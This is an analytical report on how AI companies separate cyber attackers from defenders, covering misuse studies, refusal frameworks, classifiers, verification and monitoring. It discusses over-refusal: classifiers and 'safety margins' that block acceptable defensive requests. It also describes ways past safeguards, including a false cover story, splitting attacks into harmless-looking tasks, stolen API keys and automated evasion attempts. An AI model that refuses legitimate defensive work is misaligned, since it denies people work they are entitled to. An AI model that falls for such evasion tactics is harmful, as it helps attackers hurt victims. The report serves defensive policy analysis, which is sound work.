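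For n-days, Irregular suggests that a company might refuse to write exploits for flaws published very recently but agree to write them for older flaws that most systems should already have patched. This could delay attackers during the patch gap, but it would also hinder defenders who need a working exploit quickly to test their own systems. The model also may not know how recent a fix is when someone supplies only two versions of a program and asks what changed.

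The most detailed evidence about attackers' actions comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They studied 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. Most of the accounts, 560, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, but this was the technique that best predicted a high score. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

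The sender's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the number of techniques used correlated just as weakly with the score (0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it had linked many stages of an attack into an operation that Claude could carry out largely by itself.

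These results suggest that a company learns more from what an account does inside a network than from how expert its questions sound. But the risk score includes how much the model contributed to the harm and how serious the effects were or could have been, so accounts that worked inside victims' networks would be expected to score higher. Guru and colleagues also studied only banned accounts, so they measured how often attackers take certain actions but not how often defenders do. Penetration testers also move from machine to machine, because clients want to know how far an intruder could get.

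GTG-1002 is the clearest example of detection from context. The group's false story worked for long enough to launch the campaign, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. This speed was evidence of automation but not of malice, since legitimate testing tools can be just as fast. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. A sequence of actions becomes suspicious only after some of them have happened, so this kind of evidence may come too late for the first victims.

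An account's history is useful only if the account belongs to the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. In another case, an extortionist used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

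In May, Google also saw some groups register accounts automatically and soon cancel them, or share a pool of accounts through a relay service, which leaves little useful history on any one person. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that AI companies look for traces of these relay services in their network data, and says that such data has helped it disrupt attackers. This is further evidence that information from outside the conversation can help identify attackers, although Google does not report how many attackers it misses or how many legitimate users it suspects.

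Even a genuine record of defensive work can be misleading, because the person who did the work may also be an attacker. One person who broke into and extorted two companies claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

Telling attackers from defenders can depend heavily on seeing the whole operation, as with a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Two members were computing students at a university in Hunan, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in a major security product and tested the results in its own lab. Anthropic says the group found several this way, and that a separate search of network devices yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

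This is stronger evidence that attackers use AI to discover unknown flaws than the criminals' script Google found in May, because Anthropic could observe the research itself. Anthropic does not say whether the software's makers confirmed the flaws. On its own, the research would have looked much like a security company's work. But the group also targeted about fifty organisations, tried to break into government network devices of the kind it had been studying, and took citizens' records from an agency in Southeast Asia.

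Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the research or the intrusions first. It could connect them because the group used Claude for both. If the group had used another company's model for the intrusions, Anthropic would have seen only the research, which looked legitimate.

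## Safeguards that do not rely on familiar terms

When an attacker and a defender send the same request, an AI company has to use something other than the wording to decide whether to answer. It can consider how much an answer would help an attack, check who the customer is, or watch what an account does over several weeks. The large companies now do some of each. These safeguards can work even when attackers leave out malware names and other markers, but they also have drawbacks and gaps.

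### Irregular's five dimensions

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes that companies rate each request on five dimensions and decide which combinations of ratings to refuse. The table applies these dimensions to two requests about the invented file-exchange program.

| Dimension | What it measures | Review the code for common flaws | Find flaws and write a working exploit |
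|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of the attacker's work the model would do | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the sender were malicious | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Technical complexity | The expertise a correct answer would show | Apprentice or higher | Practitioner or expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Moderate |
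| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users send such requests | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The paper rates the contribution of two very similar requests, and describes reviews that also repair the flaws as quite common. The other entries are based on its definitions and are open to dispute.

The strictest policy in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse the exploit. It would also refuse the code review if the experts rated its risk as medium, which they might for a program that handles hospital files. Irregular acknowledges that this policy would block a lot of useful defensive work. A more permissive example policy would allow the exploit at medium risk.

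The ratings can distinguish between requests that look nearly identical. The paper compares two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Existing lists of attack techniques put both in the same category. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request low risk, fairly easy and quite common, and the Cisco request medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

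The framework has no criterion for whether a flaw is already known. The closest is technical complexity, whose highest grade includes discovering new vulnerabilities. But a high grade is a reason both to refuse and to help, because a difficult answer gives attackers and defenders alike something they could not have produced alone. The right grade for a code review also depends on which flaws the code contains, and nobody knows that until the model has examined it. The same request could lead to apprentice-level work, such as finding a textbook error, or to expert-level work, such as finding a flaw that specialists have missed for years.

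The framework is still a proposal. Experts wrote and rated requests by hand, looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment, and adjusted the dimensions. The paper reports no trial with real users and no program that assigns the ratings automatically. The experts disagreed about some ratings, and the paper says data on actual use should probably replace their guesses about frequency. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, adds that judging each request alone could miss attackers like GTG-1002, who split their work into many harmless-looking tasks.

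### What Anthropic's classifiers block

Anthropic already uses classifiers to make a similar judgement. In a post about Claude Fable 5, which it first released in June 2026, the company divides cybersecurity work into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, tampering with logs, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
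| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

The groups are based on whether attackers or defenders gain more, much as Irregular recommends. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it considers acceptable, because a borderline request might be harmful. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

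Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next version, a single model that the company released in two forms on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has stricter safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted customers and has looser ones. This lets Anthropic treat a hospital's security tester differently from an anonymous user who sends the same request.

Fable 5.1's safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's result together determine whether to block them. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful conversations and disguised versions of them, with extra weight on long agentic tasks. Neither stage needs a marker, but a classifier could learn to rely on markers, just as a model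 can when it learns to refuse.

On most interfaces, blocked requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who triggers the block may still get an answer. But Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits in tests by Xiao and colleagues. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

Anyone may now use Fable 5.1 to search source code for unknown flaws, which is the most important change in this area since Fable 5. The model still blocks searches of compiled programs, because Anthropic associates these more with attackers, who often lack the source code. This rule is easier to apply than the earlier one, which required judging what other models could find. It would hinder a group like UNC2814, which studied router firmware, but also an independent researcher who had bought the same router. It gives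 little protection to open-source software such as Linux, PHP and Firefox, because attackers can read the same code as the maintainers.

Anthropic's tests give some support for restricting exploit development more than vulnerability discovery. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 triggered a memory error in 78.7% of trials on open-source programs, about the same as the generally available Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program 17 times, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a separate test on Firefox, it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. Letting the public use Mythos 5.1 to search source code for flaws may add little to what attackers can already do. However, the first test used parts of programs that researchers already knew how to crash, so the models may still differ at finding better-hidden flaws.

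Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards also considers what attackers could do without the model. In the company's example, tricking a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it. A refusal triggered by familiar terms would miss the 2021 case and block today's, since the name Log4Shell could trigger it only after becoming famous.

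### Block rates and false alarms

Anthropic's figures for blocking attacks are encouraging, but they come from its own tests. According to SC Media, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. When an automated system tried repeatedly over up to 400 exchanges, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test on harmful examples, so that test can no longer measure improvements. Anthropic says evading the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

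False alarms are harder to measure. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 passes requests to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and includes users who never ask about any of them, so a security team could be interrupted much more often.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Fable 5's interruption rate is unknown, and the 60% figure does not show how many interruptions were mistakes.

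Anthropic also had a language model pick out the purely defensive conversations from a sample of real cybersecurity conversations. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The language model could judge only what was in the conversation, so some of the "defensive" users may have been attackers. Outside evidence is less favourable, since most of the commercial models that Saebo and colleagues tested also declined many safe requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published a false-positive rate for GPT-6 Astra.

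### From Project Glasswing to verified access

Anthropic began by choosing the defenders itself. In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. The expansion brought the total to about 200, more than the 150 that Halstead and Righetti give.

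The policy relies on a small number of organisations that can protect many others. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every Windows user can install the patch without access to the model. But the policy helps only when the flaws are in software that these organisations maintain or choose to examine, and the hypothetical company with the file-exchange program would probably not be one of them.

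In August, Anthropic began offering some of the same benefits without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a result, such as a list of flaws with suggested patches. Users cannot ask the model to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic says customers scan code they own, but does not explain how it checks ownership. Ownership matters because a suggested patch for an unknown flaw shows an attacker where the flaw is, just as a published patch does.

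In October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each level allows.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
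| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic checks the identity of everyone who applies. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Security firms that want Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as a recent credit for reporting a flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. Every level still prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

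Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted cyber access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI decided on 30 April to limit GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, about two weeks after Anthropic opened its own programme. In September, OpenAI announced that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse advanced cyber requests. It plans to expand access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

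### Who is left out

Verification can be quick for people with the right documents. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not include writing exploits. This could leave some bugs unfixed, because a working exploit can persuade maintainers to repair a bug they had set aside, as happened with PHP. Calif, the company whose researcher persuaded the PHP maintainers, could apply for the next level of access, but an independent researcher with the same skills could not.

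Small testing firms can also have difficulty meeting the requirements. A firm without an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a flaw or similar proof in its own name must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with security certificates. It must also provide a client reference or evidence of recent work. A new one-person business might not qualify even if its work is excellent.

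Volunteers who maintain open-source software can get Defense Access if they pay for a plan and verify their identity. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects. But access may not be what these volunteers need most, because some already had more reports than they could handle. A better model could add to the backlog unless it also helped check and repair the flaws.

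Some organisations may be ineligible whatever their skills. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers where an organisation operates and whether anyone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but they could exclude honest defenders in countries that Anthropic considers risky. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that fails verification may have to compete with firms that have better models.

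### What the companies watch

Monitoring is supposed to reveal what users do with an account after verification has established who opened it. Anthropic requires most verified customers to let it keep their data to look for misuse, and by default people review the conversations that its automated systems flag. Forrester reports that the company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Keeping this data allows investigators to connect requests that looked harmless individually, as Anthropic eventually did with GTG-1002.

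As an exception, some organisations that are already exempt from data storage can use the verification programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators would have much less to examine later. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

Storing conversations creates a risk for defenders too, because theirs may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Someone who stole these records could learn about zero-days without having to find them. Forrester also warns that data kept for safety monitoring could become visible to governments.

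### Safeguards and a four-month head start

In the GovAI survey, Halstead and Righetti asked how release policies would change the risk of a worm that causes more than $10 billion in damage. The question assumed the uplift scenario, in which AI helps many more hackers write elite exploits.

The survey compared three policies. Under the first, anyone can download the model and it has no safeguards. Under the second, the company keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse and protects it against attempts to evade the refusals. Under the third, the public at first gets a model with those same protections, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get a version without refusals. After four months, anyone can download the version without refusals.

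The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the second and third policies to reduce the risk compared with the first. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and many worried that capable attackers would steal the model, remove its protections and sell exploits as a service. The second policy assumes security that would probably stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker, which is a much lower standard than stopping a state.

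Participants often doubted that four months would be enough. Halstead and Righetti's estimates of patching speed help explain why. If it takes three months for 90% of users to install a patch, defenders have only one month to find the flaws and write the patches. If it takes two weeks, they have three and a half months. The PHP repair alone took about two months.

Releasing the model in the end seems unlikely to cancel the whole benefit, as some respondents argued it would, because a flaw that defenders have repaired stays repaired on every updated machine. But attackers would get the unrestricted model while some flaws were still undiscovered and some users had not installed the patches. The survey does not show which effect would be larger, and its small group of respondents answered before anyone had tried a programme like Glasswing.

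### Stolen accounts, resold access and open-weight models

An attacker who cannot pass an identity check can use the account of someone who has. The activist and the extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report both relied on stolen keys. Customers in the verification programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, which would limit the use of a stolen key to a week unless the thief could also steal its replacement. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require stronger login checks and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

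A dishonest customer can also pass on access deliberately. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for work done for clients. In an approved service, clients cannot query the model themselves and receive only finished results that the provider's staff have reviewed. A provider could break these rules. A large resale business would probably leave signs in the account's activity, but someone who occasionally sold a single exploit would be much harder to notice.

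None of these checks applies to open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them privately, with no account to verify, no one monitoring conversations, and no company able to withdraw access. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived between August and November. This does not mean that one did, because a model can be close behind on most cyber tasks and still be much worse at writing difficult exploits.

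Restrictions on the leading models are temporary, much like the survey's third policy, because open-weight models eventually catch up. Even perfect classifiers would mostly give defenders time to find and repair flaws. The case for blocking defenders is also weaker for tasks that an open-weight model can already do, since attackers may find those tasks easy whatever the company decides. Defenders can use open-weight models too, but they need the equipment and skill to run them.

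### N-days, zero-days and faster patching

These safeguards affect known and unknown flaws differently. Faster patching is a useful comparison because it protects users whatever model an attacker has.

| Measure | Effect on n-days | Effect on zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking exploit writing | Can delay attacks while users install the patch | Can delay attacks, but the flaw stays open until someone finds and repairs it |
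| Blocking searches of compiled programs | Should hinder patch comparison for products such as Windows | Hinders discovery in closed products, but not in open-source software |
| Early access for defenders | May create more n-days, because every repair publishes a clue | Can remove flaws before attackers find them |
| Verified access | Lets defenders test whether a published flaw endangers their systems | Lets approved researchers investigate and demonstrate new flaws |
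| Account monitoring | Can interrupt a campaign after it starts | Can do the same, but may not recognise research as part of an attack |
| Faster patching | Closes the flaw | Helps only once a patch exists |

For n-days, the value of delaying an attacker depends on how quickly users install patches. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft's figures for the 2021 flaws in its Exchange email servers. Owners had patched 80% of servers after 10 days and more than 92% after 23 days. At that speed, a classifier that delayed an attack from the first day to the tenth would leave only a fifth of the servers vulnerable. But in data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. If users patched at a steady rate, the same delay would protect only about 5% of them.

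The Exchange figures are probably better than usual because attackers were already using the flaws, so owners had an urgent reason to patch. Halstead and Righetti expect policy to have more effect than AI on how quickly patches are installed. Governments and software makers could therefore reduce the danger from n-days by speeding up patching, even if classifiers did not improve. Without faster patching, blocking exploits on the leading models may only postpone many attacks until open-weight models catch up.

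Installing patches faster cannot protect anyone from a flaw that has no patch. The case for giving defenders early access is stronger for these flaws, because it can lead to a patch before an attacker finds the same flaw. But many of the flaws that Anthropic reported in May were still unpatched in November, so finding them earlier had not yet protected the software's users.
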